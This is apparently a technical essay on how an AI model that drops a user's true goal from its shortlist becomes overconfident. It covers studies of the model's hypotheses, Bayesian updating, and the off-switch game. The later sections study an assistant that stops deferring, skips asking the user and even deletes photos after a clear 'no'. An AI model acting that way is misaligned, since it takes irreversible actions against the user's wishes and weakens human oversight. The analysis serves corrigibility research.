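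On AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions, Tang and colleagues found that larger models produced more of the correct answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the average number available. Their method, CircleClar, prompts a model several times for every plausible answer, then has it write a clarified question for each candidate. It keeps a candidate if the model reliably gives the same answer to the clarified question. This removes unreliable candidates but cannot add an answer that was on none of the lists.

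To estimate how often the assistant's list leaves out a real user's goal, a designer needs to know what users wanted. The designer could ask them after the task, then count how often the list had missed their goal.

### Asking for the whole list in one reply

Many assistants do not sample goals independently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, for instance, prompt the model to write five distinct hypotheses in a single reply. The model generates the fifth with the first four in its context, so the formula (1 − q)^k no longer applies.

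A single reply listing several hypotheses can be better or worse than separate samples. The instruction to make the hypotheses distinct may lead the model to include the insurance goal, which five independent samples would include only 23 per cent of the time. But the model may also write "free up storage", "make room on the disk", "stop the low-space warning", "clear space for new files" and "reduce the size of the folder", which are all the same goal for practical purposes.

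The Good-Turing estimate does not work on such a list either. Each of the five entries appears once, so the estimate is 5 ÷ 5 = 1 whether or not the list is complete. A designer would have to request several lists separately and check whether each new list still added goals.

The best recent evidence on this choice comes from *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026), in which a language model turns requests for figures into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. One request is for the average rental price per day of a group of films. This could reasonably mean either the average of the films' daily prices or their average price divided by their average rental period. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, the first method gives $2.00 and the second gives $1.50.

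Xu and colleagues wrote 204 such requests, each with two valid interpretations, along with versions that specified one interpretation or the other. They asked four models for a query, any assumption the request left open, and queries for other interpretations. Counting only the requests where a model could compute both interpretations when each was specified, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both 58 per cent of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48 per cent, Claude Haiku 4.5 31 per cent and GPT-6 Luna 15 per cent. When asked directly, the models could compute 72 to 94 per cent of the interpretations they had left out, so most omissions did not come from a lack of ability.

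Repeated sampling was a poor way to find the other interpretation. On 55 of the requests, each model was sampled five separate times with a prompt that asked only for SQL, and no model gave both interpretations for more than 14 requests. When the prompt also asked for assumptions and alternatives, Sonnet gave both for 34 requests with only one reply per request. The samples probably repeated one another because the models had strong preferences. On requests about ties and counting, when the models' main answer was one of the two interpretations, it followed the usual convention of database benchmarks 76 to 91 per cent of the time.

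In a further test with 111 requests, the prompt allowed more than one interpretation from the start. One call to Sonnet returned both interpretations for 64 requests, and combining three calls returned both for 72. Listing the interpretations first and then answering each in its own call returned both for 78, using 2.6 calls on average. With the same three methods, GPT-6 Sol returned both for 47, 60 and 62 requests.

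Longer lists can include more unnecessary candidates. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) compares a system that always generates five candidate queries with one that adds a candidate only when it finds a plausible competing interpretation. The first system found more of the valid interpretations, but for 76 per cent of requests it also produced unnecessary ones, each of which might lead to a pointless question to the user. The second produced 1.76 candidates on average, and a larger share of its candidates were valid (precision of 0.658 against 0.589).

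These results concern readings of a request's wording or of a calculation, and the researchers knew the valid readings in advance. Coverage could well be lower for goals that the wording doesn't suggest, such as an insurance claim when the request is "clean up my photo folder."

### When every valid hypothesis can be counted

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HypoSpace*, test how much of a complete set of hypotheses a model can find. They use three kinds of puzzle in which a computer can list every valid answer:

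- **Causal graphs.** The model learns which parts of a system change when someone disturbs one part, and proposes diagrams of what causes what. If disturbing A changes both B and C, and there is no other evidence, five diagrams fit.
- **Block structures.** The model sees a structure from above and proposes how high each stack is, with no floating blocks. Three occupied squares and a maximum height of three give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possibilities.
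- **Genetic rules.** The model sees whether parents and offspring have a trait and proposes logical formulas, made with operators such as "and", "or" and "not", that would explain the pattern.

Chen and colleagues score each set of proposals in three ways. Validity is the share of proposals that fit the observations. Uniqueness is the share that do not repeat an earlier proposal, counting trivial variants such as "x and y" and "y and x" as the same. Coverage, which they call recovery, is the share of all valid hypotheses that appear among the proposals. The number of proposals equals the number of valid hypotheses, so a model that never repeated itself or made a mistake would score 100 per cent on all three.

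The table gives validity, uniqueness and coverage, in that order, at the hardest of the three standard levels.

| Model | Causal graphs (%) | Block structures (%) | Genetic rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 / 99 / 99 | 100 / 99 / 99 | 65 / 50 / 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 99 / 99 | 100 / 95 / 95 | 52 / 49 / 47 |
| Grok 4 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 41 / 38 / 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98 / 81 / 80 | 99 / 86 / 85 | 41 / 37 / 36 |
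| Claude Opus 4 | 59 / 90 / 51 | 62 / 81 / 49 | 37 / 24 / 24 |
| GPT-4o | 73 / 23 / 7 | 19 / 58 / 14 | 68 / 21 / 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 / 38 / 2 | 11 / 67 / 6 | 67 / 14 / 11 |

A model's proposals can be mostly valid and still miss most of the possibilities. On causal graphs, almost three-quarters of GPT-4o's proposals were valid, but it kept returning to the same few and found only 7 per cent of the possible graphs.

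The three strongest models had almost perfect scores on the first two tasks, so Chen and colleagues gave them larger versions. Every proposal was still valid. With 160 valid causal graphs, coverage fell to 71 per cent for GPT-5, 72 per cent for Gemini and 58 per cent for Grok. With 125 valid block structures, it fell to 75, 65 and 79 per cent respectively.

Chen and colleagues interpret these declines as mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on a few typical answers. But a sampler that drew 160 times, independently, from 160 equally likely graphs would cover only 63 per cent of them on average, because some draws would be repeats. Two of the three models beat that figure on causal graphs, and all three beat it on block structures, although they had the advantage of seeing the earlier proposals in each prompt and could try to avoid them. The results therefore show incomplete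 coverage, but they do not show mode collapse in these three models.

The paper's theory, unlike its experiments, assumes independent samples. It divides the valid hypotheses into K common ones, with a combined probability of α, and a rare remainder:

expected number of different hypotheses found in N samples ≤ K + N(1 − α)

The K common hypotheses add at most K to the count of distinct hypotheses sampled. A rare hypothesis with probability p has at most an Np chance of appearing in N samples, and the probabilities of the rare hypotheses add up to 1 − α, so together they add at most N(1 − α) on average. If 10 of 160 hypotheses had 95 per cent of the probability, 160 samples would find at most 10 + 160 × 0.05 = 18 hypotheses on average, or 11 per cent of the 160. In the photo example, K is 3 and α is 0.95, so the bound for 20 samples is 4, and the exact average is 3.6.

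Chen and colleagues also tried to raise coverage on the hardest genetic-rule puzzles by changing the settings that control how random a model's output is and by tripling the number of proposals. Neither helped consistently. With triple the proposals, coverage rose by 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4 but fell by 1.4 for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini. If the samples were independent, a longer run could not lower coverage on average, so the declines must come from chance or from the longer history in the prompt.

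The models missed valid formulas partly because they favored simple ones. At the hardest level, none of the seven models found any valid formula with four or five operators. When Chen and colleagues asked for formulas of each length separately, four models found at least one of these longer formulas, but overall coverage rose for only four models and fell by 19 points for DeepSeek-R1. The method also used the number of valid formulas of each length to decide how many proposals to request at that length, and an assistant would not have comparable counts for its user's possible goals.

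In another test, three models had to explain their reasoning on a puzzle with 40 valid formulas. GPT-4o found nine and indicated that its list was complete. Gemini found 23 and Grok found 22, and both stopped on the grounds that they had enough. An assistant should not rely on a model's own statement that a list is complete.

The models in *HypoSpace* date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have better coverage. The puzzles also differ from user goals in that the prompt contains everything needed to work out the full set.

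### Ten hypotheses or one

Keeping more hypotheses does not help much if the model is very unlikely to generate the right one. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*. They use the Box Task, a puzzle from an earlier experiment with 100 children aged 7 to 10. The player has 13 keys and must open five boxes. The number on the key has to match the number of shapes on the box, but a teacher says that each key opens the box of the same colour, which is true only of the red box.

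Qin and colleagues had language models write possible rules as short computer programs. A particle filter weighted the programs by how well they explained the results so far and chose the next key to try. After each attempt, the language model rewrote the program that fitted the evidence worst.

DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.1 each worked with ten programs at a time, while GPT-5.2 worked with one. DeepSeek never found the true rule, even when the prompt fully described every box and the right key always worked. GPT-5.2 found it in some runs. Because the models differed as well as the number of programs, the effect of using ten programs instead of one can't be separated from the effect of the model. Still, working with ten programs was not enough to make up for DeepSeek's failure to propose the right rule.

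All the models proposed a narrow range of rules, most of which matched keys to boxes by colour, shape or number. Qin and colleagues saw no plausible but less obvious rules, such as one that changes after ten attempts. The models also always began with the teacher's colour rule, whereas 21 of the 100 children began with a key of a different colour.

A model could open all five boxes without finding the true rule. Some of DeepSeek's final programs accepted a key if either its shape or its number matched the box, which was enough to open all five after some failed attempts. Similarly, 66 children opened every box, but only 15 went on to apply the true rule to new ones.

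## Why later evidence does not restore a dropped goal

An assistant that starts with a poor estimate of a goal's probability can usually correct it as the user says more. It cannot do this for a goal it has dropped. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and the prior of a dropped goal is zero:

posterior of a dropped goal = (0 × likelihood) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over the retained goals) = 0

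Even if the evidence has a likelihood of 1 under the dropped goal, that goal's posterior probability is still zero. It stays zero at every later step, because each posterior is the prior for the next piece of evidence. Bayes' rule breaks down only if the user says something that has zero probability under every retained goal, since it then divides zero by zero.

Suppose the user of the photo assistant says that some of the pictures matter for a claim. A user who wants to keep every original for the insurer would say this 60 per cent of the time, and a user with another goal only 1 or 2 per cent of the time. The table shows how the remark changes the beliefs of an assistant that kept all four goals on its shortlist and one that kept only the first three.

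| Goal | Likelihood of the remark | Probability with all four goals | Probability with three goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free up storage | 0.01 | 0.40 → 0.09 | 0.42 → 0.32 |
| Tidy the albums for sharing | 0.02 | 0.30 → 0.14 | 0.32 → 0.48 |
| Remove poor pictures | 0.01 | 0.25 → 0.06 | 0.26 → 0.20 |
| Keep every original for the claim | 0.60 | 0.05 → 0.71 | 0 → 0 |
| Average payoff of deleting | | 2.8 → −68.3 | 8.2 → 7.7 |

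If the assistant considers all four goals, the remark changes its assessment of deletion from mildly good to terrible. An assistant that considers only three takes the remark as a sign that the user wants to tidy the albums, and still estimates the value of deletion at about 7.7.

Even a very low prior would have prevented this. If the assistant had given the insurance goal a probability of 0.1 per cent, one such remark would have raised it to about 4 per cent and a second to about 65 per cent.

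*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) describes the same limit in a game of 20 Questions, where a language model tries to guess an animal. Under strict Bayesian updating, the set of candidate animals can only shrink, so the model could not consider an animal missing from its first list unless something added new candidates.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also assigned zeros by mistake when it had to work out which of four fictional proteins had produced two test results. It was told not to simulate the answer. It reasoned that two of the proteins almost never had the property that the results pointed to, and gave both a probability of exactly zero. The correct probabilities were 0.16 and 0.26. When the model could run code, it came within about 0.015 of the correct figure for all four proteins. An assistant can therefore lose a goal that is on its list if a language model gives an unlikely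 goal a probability of zero.

### The matching condition for sampled goals

Methods that sample goals have a matching limit. The weighting in the word-guessing game, which corrects for how often each hypothesis is proposed, is an example of a general method called importance sampling. For the method to be valid, the proposal distribution must give positive probability to every hypothesis that has positive posterior probability:

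if posterior(goal) > 0, then proposal(goal) > 0

*Dynamic Online Processor-Native Inference for State Estimation* (2026) explains that when hypotheses are missing from the shortlist, the program never samples them and the result is biased. Drawing more samples does not remove the bias.

The condition is necessary, but a short list can satisfy it and still fail. It holds for the insurance goal, for example, yet five samples will probably miss that goal. According to *Flexible Transformations for Bayesian Score Calibration* (2026), the weights can have very large or even infinite variance where the proposal probability is far below the target. In practice, a rare goal is missing from most lists and gets a very large weight in the few that include it.

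Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out roughly how many samples are enough. The answer is e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here it compares the posterior with the proposal distribution:

D = the sum over all goals of posterior × ln(posterior ÷ proposal)

If the evidence eventually points almost entirely to one goal, and the model proposes that goal with probability q, then D is about ln(1/q) and e^D is about 1/q. This agrees with the earlier figure of 3/q, apart from the factor of three.

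The number of samples needed also depends on what the user says later. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), which samples tens to hundreds of hypotheses written as sentences, notes that the approximation is good if the samples account for much of the posterior probability. The three retained photo goals account for 95 per cent of the probability before the remark about the claim and 29 per cent after it, so a list that was nearly complete when the assistant wrote it can become a bad one as the conversation continues.

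An assistant can also meet the condition without protecting the user. Large Language Bayes, a method for combining statistical models that a language model writes, uses the language model's own proposal probabilities as the prior, so these probabilities cancel out of the weights and leave only the likelihood. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (2026) points out that the sampler remains correct even if the language model inflates some hypotheses by expressing them in many different ways. "Correct" here means faithful to the language model's prior. If an assistant used this method and its model never generated the insurance goal, that goal would have a prior and a posterior of zero. The condition would hold, but the calculation would converge on a belief that excludes what the user wants.

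### The order of the evidence

With a full list of goals, the order of the user's remarks makes no difference, provided each remark depends only on the goal, because the likelihoods multiply and a product is the same in any order. If the user mentions both the full disk and the claim, the insurance goal has a probability of 51 per cent in either order, and deletion is worth about −47.

When an assistant resamples, the order of the user's remarks matters. If it resamples after the remark about the full disk, it will probably lose the insurance goal, as in the earlier example, and the remark about the claim will come too late. If the user mentions the claim first, the goal rises to 71 per cent and has less than a 1 per cent chance of disappearing. *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) notes that resampling can only select from the original draws, so it cannot bring back a lost goal.

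People's beliefs also depend on the order in which they see evidence. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) models an earlier experiment in which people saw seven numbers one at a time and guessed the category they came from. Six were multiples of three and the other was 31. People who saw 30, 31 and 33 first tended to settle on "numbers around 30". People who saw 31 near the end settled on multiples of three and ignored the 31.

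Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced this with a particle filter in which a language model revises the hypotheses after each new number. In the human experiment, a distracting memory task made people stick more to their first idea, and cutting the number of particles from 70 to 20 had the same effect in the model. Because this model can add hypotheses, the result suggests that early evidence can have a lasting influence even when a list can be revised, especially if the list is short.

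### The one visible sign of error

The assistant with three goals has one clue that something is wrong. It assigned the remark about the claim a probability of only 0.013, and the remark had a probability of no more than 0.02 under any of its goals.

The posterior does not show whether a remark fits any of the three goals well, because Bayes' rule uses only the ratios of the likelihoods. Likelihoods of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 would have left the assistant with exactly the same belief as the actual values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. A remark that fits the tidying goal perfectly can therefore leave the assistant as confident as one that hardly fits any of the three.

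*Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* illustrates the problem with a test of two hypotheses about a success rate. One hypothesis specifies an exact rate, and the other says the rate is lower, with all lower values equally likely. After n successes in a row, the evidence favours the exact rate by n + 1 to 1, whatever that rate is. If the exact rate is 1 per cent, 20 straight successes favour it by 21 to 1, although nobody who saw them would believe the rate was 1 per cent.

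A designer could record the probability of each remark before the normalising step removes it, and have the assistant propose new goals when the fit is poor. But a low probability is hard to interpret by itself. There are so many ways to say something that any exact sentence is improbable under every goal, including the true one. The figure of 0.60 refers to a kind of remark, and an assistant without the insurance goal would not know that this goal makes such remarks common. Some users with other goals also mention claims, and in this example they make up 29 per cent of the people who do.

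### What the assistant ends up believing

If the user keeps talking and the true goal is still missing, the assistant's belief usually moves towards the retained goal whose predictions are closest to what the user says. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up within a set of hypotheses he called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the truth if the truth is among the hypotheses, but otherwise it may contain several wrong ones. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends the theory to very large families of hypotheses and shows that belief gathers around those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth.

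In this use, the divergence compares what the user actually says with what a goal predicts:

D(goal) = the average of ln(true probability of a remark ÷ its probability under the goal)

After n independent remarks, the odds of retained goal A over retained goal B grow roughly in proportion to e^(n × [D(B) − D(A)]), where D measures how poorly a goal fits the user's remarks. If the conversation is long enough, even a small difference in fit therefore makes the assistant nearly certain of the better-fitting goal of the two.

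Suppose each remark by the user with the insurance goal has a 60 per cent chance of mentioning the claim. D is 1.68 for tidying and 2.09 for each of the other two retained goals, so all three fit badly, but tidying fits better than the others by 0.41 per remark. After ten remarks, six of which mention the claim, the assistant's confidence that the user wants to tidy the albums for sharing has risen to 97 per cent, even though that goal is wrong. The assistant still estimates that deletion is worth 6.1.

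This result depends on conditions that *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) sets out for the standard case. The observations are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, a single hypothesis is closest to the truth, and the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of that hypothesis. The paper also gives examples of infinite families for which these conditions are not enough. A list of three goals easily meets the requirement about the prior, but the assumption of independence is doubtful in a conversation, since each remark responds to the previous ones.

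### When belief does not settle

When two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, evidence cannot show which is better, but it can still produce near certainty in one of them. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) considers a fair coin and two wrong hypotheses, that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time or 60 per cent. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60 per cent by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, a surplus of only 12 heads or tails raises the probability assigned to one hypothesis above 99 per cent, and surpluses of that size are normal in long sequences. After 1,000 tosses, the probability assigned to each hypothesis lies between 1 and 99 per cent in only 27 per cent of cases. After a million tosses, this happens in less than 1 per cent of cases.

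The logarithm of the odds follows a random walk, which keeps returning to its starting point. In a single endless sequence of tosses, belief would therefore swing repeatedly between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a more extreme result for classification problems with infinitely many hypotheses, where most of the probability can stay on bad hypotheses forever while the most probable hypothesis keeps changing.

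Exact ties are rare, but near ties can take a long time to resolve. When Yang and Zhu replaced the 40 per cent hypothesis with 42 per cent, which is slightly closer to the truth, the new hypothesis eventually became the most probable. After 1,000 tosses, however, the worse hypothesis still had more than 99 per cent of the probability in about 15 per cent of cases. This does not happen when both hypotheses err in the same direction, as they would if the pair were 40 and 42 per cent. An assistant has far fewer than 1,000 remarks to learn from, so it may stop well before the closest goal becomes the most probable.

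Belief can also keep moving because the assistant's own actions affect the evidence. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study an agent that acts, observes the consequence and updates its belief, but none of its hypotheses is true. Which hypothesis is closest to the truth depends on how often the agent has taken each action. Sometimes the agent settles on one action. In other cases it keeps switching, but the share of time it spends on each action settles. The paper also gives examples in which even the shares keep changing.

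A photo assistant could get into a cycle like this if the user's answers about disk space fit tidying better and the answers about albums fit storage better. It would keep switching between those two goals, and its questions would never lead it to the insurance claim.

### Whether a similar goal can stand in

One objection is that goals described in natural language, unlike coin biases, overlap in meaning, so a broader or similar goal may substitute for the missing one. In the surprise-party scenario, for example, "spicy food fanatic" could have led Carol to a restaurant that a lover of Korean food would enjoy, even though no hypothesis mentioned Korean food.

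The objection is correct that an exact match is unnecessary. The user needs only a stand-in that recommends the right action, but Bayes' rule selects one by how well it predicts what the user says. The next table adds a fourth goal, with a prior of 0.05, to the assistant's shortlist and compares the results after the remark about the claim. The figures for the two stand-ins are invented.

| Fourth goal on the list | Likelihood of the remark | Payoff of deleting | Probability after the remark | Average payoff of deleting |
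|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every original for the claim (the true goal) | 0.60 | −100 | 0.71 | −68.3 |
| Keep anything that might be needed later | 0.10 | −60 | 0.29 | −11.7 |
| Choose the clearest pictures for the insurer | 0.60 | +6 | 0.71 | +6.5 |

The goal "keep anything that might be needed later" makes the remark only a sixth as likely as the true goal does, but it still prevents the deletion because it shares the true goal's most important consequence.

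The goal "Choose the clearest pictures for the insurer" predicts the remark as well as the true goal does, but acting on it would mean deleting eight of the nine photos of the ceiling. It also removes the only sign of error, because the assistant now expects the remark with a probability of 0.043, exactly as it would with the true goal on its list, and a check for poor fit would find nothing unusual. A stand-in for the true goal that predicts well but leads to the wrong action is therefore more dangerous than no stand-in, at least for an assistant that relies on such a check.

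A vague goal does not guarantee protection either, because a language model may judge it differently depending on how it is worded. Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro about the same event in two phrasings, in separate conversations. It gave a 3 per cent chance of at least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, but a 10 per cent chance of the death toll reaching four figures. Asking related questions in a single conversation made the answers much more consistent. An assistant that scores each goal in a separate call could give quite different likelihoods to "keep anything that might be needed later" and "don't lose anything important".

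Adding the true goal beside a stand-in that predicts the same remarks would not reveal which one the user has, because evidence cannot separate hypotheses that predict it equally well. If both start at 5 per cent, they remain equally likely however often the user mentions the claim. The user's answer to a direct question, such as "May I delete the near-identical pictures of the ceiling?", separates them. An assistant that holds only the stand-in expects the answer to be yes, which also affects the value of deferring.

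## When deferring stops being worth anything to the assistant

An assistant that is certain the user will say yes gains nothing by asking. A short list of goals can make it certain, because the assistant can foresee only the objections that come from goals on the list. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small game to show when asking is worthwhile.

### The off-switch game

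A robot is considering one action, which would be worth U to a human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first. It can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then permits the action or switches the robot off. Both players receive the same payoff:

| Robot's choice | Payoff if the human would permit the action | Payoff if the human would stop it |
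|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Defer | U | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied when a robot would leave its off switch enabled. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable the switch, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off. In the photo example, the switch corresponds to the user's chance to say no before the assistant deletes anything.

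The value of deferring is the expected payoff from deferring minus the expected payoff of the better alternative:

value of deferring = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

E stands for the average over the robot's belief, and π(U) is the probability that the human permits an action worth U. A human who never errs permits every action worth zero or more and stops all the others. For such a human, Theorem 1 of the paper establishes two things:

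1. The value of deferring is never negative.
2. It is greater than zero if the robot's belief gives positive probability both to the action being good (U > 0) and to its being bad (U < 0).

The proof compares deferring with each alternative in turn. Deferring has the same result as acting when the action is good, and avoids the loss when the action is bad. Its advantage over acting is therefore the probability of a bad action times the average loss from one. Deferring has the same result as doing nothing when the action is bad, and collects the gain when the action is good, so its advantage over doing nothing is the probability of a good action times the average gain. The value of deferring is the smaller of these two advantages:

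value of deferring = min{P(U > 0) × average gain, P(U < 0) × average loss}

Neither term can be negative, which proves the first part of the theorem. Both terms are positive if both probabilities are, which proves the second part. The converse also follows from the formula and matters more here. If the belief gives zero probability to the action being bad, the second term is zero, and so is the value of deferring.

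Deferring has value only if the human's choice depends on U. If the human switched the robot off at random, deferring would block good actions as often as bad ones, so it could never beat whichever is better, acting or doing nothing.

### Four goals compared with three

An assistant that holds all four photo goals expects 2.8 from deleting at once. If it asks first, a user who wants storage, tidier albums or fewer poor pictures says yes, and a user with an insurance claim says no:

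deferring = 4.0 + 1.8 + 2.0 + 0 = 7.8

The value of deferring is 7.8 − 2.8 = 5.0, which is the 5 per cent probability of the insurance goal times the loss of 100 that asking the question would avoid.

An assistant that considers only the first three goals expects about 8.2 from deleting at once. Asking has the same expected value because the assistant expects every possible user to say yes, so the value of deferring is 0.

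The previous section's remark about a claim does not change this, because it lowers the three-goal assistant's estimates for deleting and asking by the same amount. For the four-goal assistant, the remark makes doing nothing the best alternative to asking, but asking is still worth 2.3 more because the user might want the deletion after all.

People often summarise results like Theorem 1 as "uncertain machines defer", which doesn't distinguish uncertainty about the user's goal from uncertainty about what to do. Without the insurance goal, the assistant has no doubt about whether to delete, though it is still unsure what the user wants. It gives none of the three remaining goals more than 42 per cent. Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a belief is, falls only from 1.77 to 1.56 bits, close to the three-goal maximum of 1.58.

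This case is easy to overlook in the original paper because much of its analysis assumes that the belief about U is Gaussian, a bell curve. A bell curve gives some probability to every value, good or bad, so deferring to an error-free human is always worth more than zero. But that value can be too small to offer much protection in practice. If the three-goal assistant's belief were a bell curve with the same mean and spread, deferring would be worth less than a millionth of a unit.

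### From indifference to a reason not to ask

When deferring has a value of 0, the assistant is indifferent between asking the user and acting, because it estimates that both lead to the same result. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, make the same point about a robot that already knows U. It can predict the user's answer, but proposing the action carries no penalty, so it has no preference. A designer could break such ties with a rule that the assistant always asks.

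The tie depends on the assumptions that asking doesn't burden the user and that the user never decides wrongly. Suppose first that reading and answering the question lowers the user's reward by 0.5. The assistant shares this reward, so the reduction applies to it too. The four-goal assistant still has a strong reason to ask, but the three-goal assistant now expects to lose 0.5 by asking.

Next, suppose that asking is free but the user decides wrongly 5 per cent of the time, permitting a harmful deletion or stopping a useful one. With four goals, the expected payoff from asking is

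0.95 × 7.8 + 0.05 × (−5.0) = 7.16

which is still well above 2.8. With three goals, it is 0.95 × 8.21 = 7.80, which is below 8.21. The three-goal assistant has no harmful deletion to fear, so the only effect it can foresee is that the user might block a good one.

| Assumption | Four goals: act / ask | Value of deferring | Three goals: act / ask | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking is free, user never errs | 2.8 / 7.8 | +5.0 | 8.2 / 8.2 | 0 |
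| Asking costs 0.5 | 2.8 / 7.3 | +4.5 | 8.2 / 7.7 | −0.5 |
| User errs 5% of the time | 2.8 / 7.2 | +4.4 | 8.2 / 7.8 | −0.4 |
| Both | 2.8 / 6.7 | +3.9 | 8.2 / 7.3 | −0.9 |

The pattern does not depend on these particular numbers. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the robot's best choice for any belief about U and any pattern of human error. They found that five quantities decide it: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each of those two cases. Rearranging their expected values, and leaving out any cost of asking, gives a simple test. Deferring beats acting only if

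P(bad) × P(human stops it if bad) × average loss > P(good) × P(human stops it if good) × average gain

The left side is the loss that the user's veto prevents, and the right side is the value lost to mistaken vetoes. If the action isn't bad under any goal left on the shortlist, the left side is zero, so any chance of a mistaken veto makes acting better than asking. With all four goals on the shortlist, the assistant would keep asking as long as the user's error rate was below 39 per cent.

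A flat error rate is crude, because people make fewer mistakes when a lot is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also consider a "noisily rational" human, who permits an action worth U with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β)). A larger β means more mistakes, mostly when U is close to zero. With β set to 2, a user who wants storage would wrongly stop the deletion less than 1 per cent of the time, and a user with an insurance claim would practically never permit it. The value of deferring would then be 4.9 for the four-goal assistant and about −0.16 for the three-goal assistant, which is small but enough that the three-goal assistant would not defer.

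According to the paper's Corollary 1, deferring is optimal for a robot that is completely certain of U only if the human is rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the toddler does not, so nobody would want the car to offer the toddler an off switch. The three-goal assistant reasons about its user as the car reasons about the toddler, but its confidence comes from a gap in its list of goals.

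### What the user loses

Dropping the insurance goal changes the assistant's estimate of the value of deferring, but not the real value to users, because their goals haven't changed. The report assumes that the four probabilities match how often users hold each goal, so the four-goal figures in the table are also the true averages. With both the cost and the errors included, the three-goal assistant expects to gain 0.9 by skipping the question, but skipping it actually loses 3.9 on average.

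The loss varies greatly between users. For the one user in twenty with a claim, asking improves the result by 94.5, because it replaces a certain loss of 100 with a 5 per cent chance of that loss, plus the small loss from asking the question. For the other nineteen, asking makes the result worse by 0.9 on average, as the assistant calculates. Most conversations will therefore seem to confirm the assistant's policy. A designer who reviewed ten conversations would have a 60 per cent chance of finding no user with a claim.

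Theorem 1 still holds for the three-goal assistant, but it concerns the robot's belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that this belief starts out equal to the distribution from which U is actually drawn. Leaving possible goals off the shortlist breaks that assumption. A robot whose belief is too narrow follows the same rule and gets the wrong answer, consistent with the paper's warning that a robot overconfident in its estimates "will be difficult to correct".

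Suppose the three-goal assistant asks anyway, perhaps because of a rule about ties, and the user with the claim says no. If the assistant assumes that users never err, this answer was impossible under every goal on its list. If it assumes a 5 per cent error rate, the refusal was equally likely under all three goals, so its belief doesn't change. It still estimates that deletion is worth 8.2 and concludes that the user has made a mistake. For the four-goal assistant, the same refusal raises the probability of the insurance goal from 5 to 50 per cent and lowers its estimate of deletion's value to about −46.

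Whether the user's "no" has any effect then depends on whether the assistant has to obey it. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) distinguishes deferring, which commits the robot to the human's answer, from learning, which lets the robot hear the answer and then choose freely. The original paper treats the two as nearly the same. A 1967 theorem by I. J. Good shows that free information never lowers the expected payoff of an agent that updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. The theorem covers learning but not deferring, because deferring also takes options away.

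For the three-goal assistant with a fallible user, deferring is worth −0.4 and learning is worth exactly 0, because the assistant would delete the pictures whatever the user said. An assistant that only learns from the user's answer could ask whether to delete the pictures, get a clear no, and delete them anyway.

### Whether the retained goals disagree

An assistant's reason to defer depends on whether the proposed action is good under some of its retained goals and bad under others. The assistant can therefore lose its reason to defer while it still retains the true goal, or keep that reason after the true goal is gone.

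Suppose a user has an insurance claim that the assistant has dropped from its list, and the list instead has a different fourth goal, "make a time-lapse film that uses every frame", with a probability of 5 per cent. Such a film needs the near-identical pictures, so deleting them would have a payoff of, say, −40. The user has no interest in films, but the expected payoff is now 5.8 for deleting and 7.8 for asking, so deferring is worth 2.0. It is still worth 1.0 after subtracting 0.5 for asking and allowing for a 5 per cent error rate. The assistant therefore asks, the user says no, and the photos of the ceiling are kept even though the insurance claim was not on the list.

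The assistant protects the photos because it infers the wrong goal, so it understands the user no better than before. With a 5 per cent error rate, the refusal raises the probability of the time-lapse goal from 5 to 50 per cent, and the assistant may next offer to put the ceiling photos into a film. It has avoided one irreversible mistake but will need more help to avoid smaller ones like this one.

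If a user only wants storage space and the assistant considers the usual three goals, the true goal is at the top of its list. Deferring is still worth 0, because all three goals favour deletion. Nothing goes wrong here, since this user would have agreed to the deletion. The next table compares the cases, assuming that asking carries no penalty and that there are no errors.

| User's true goal | Goals on the list besides storage, tidying and poor pictures | Is the true goal on the list? | Do the goals disagree about deletion? | Value of deferring |
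|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claim | Insurance claim | Yes | Yes | 5.0 |
| Insurance claim | Time-lapse film | No | Yes | 2.0 |
| Insurance claim | None | No | No | 0 |
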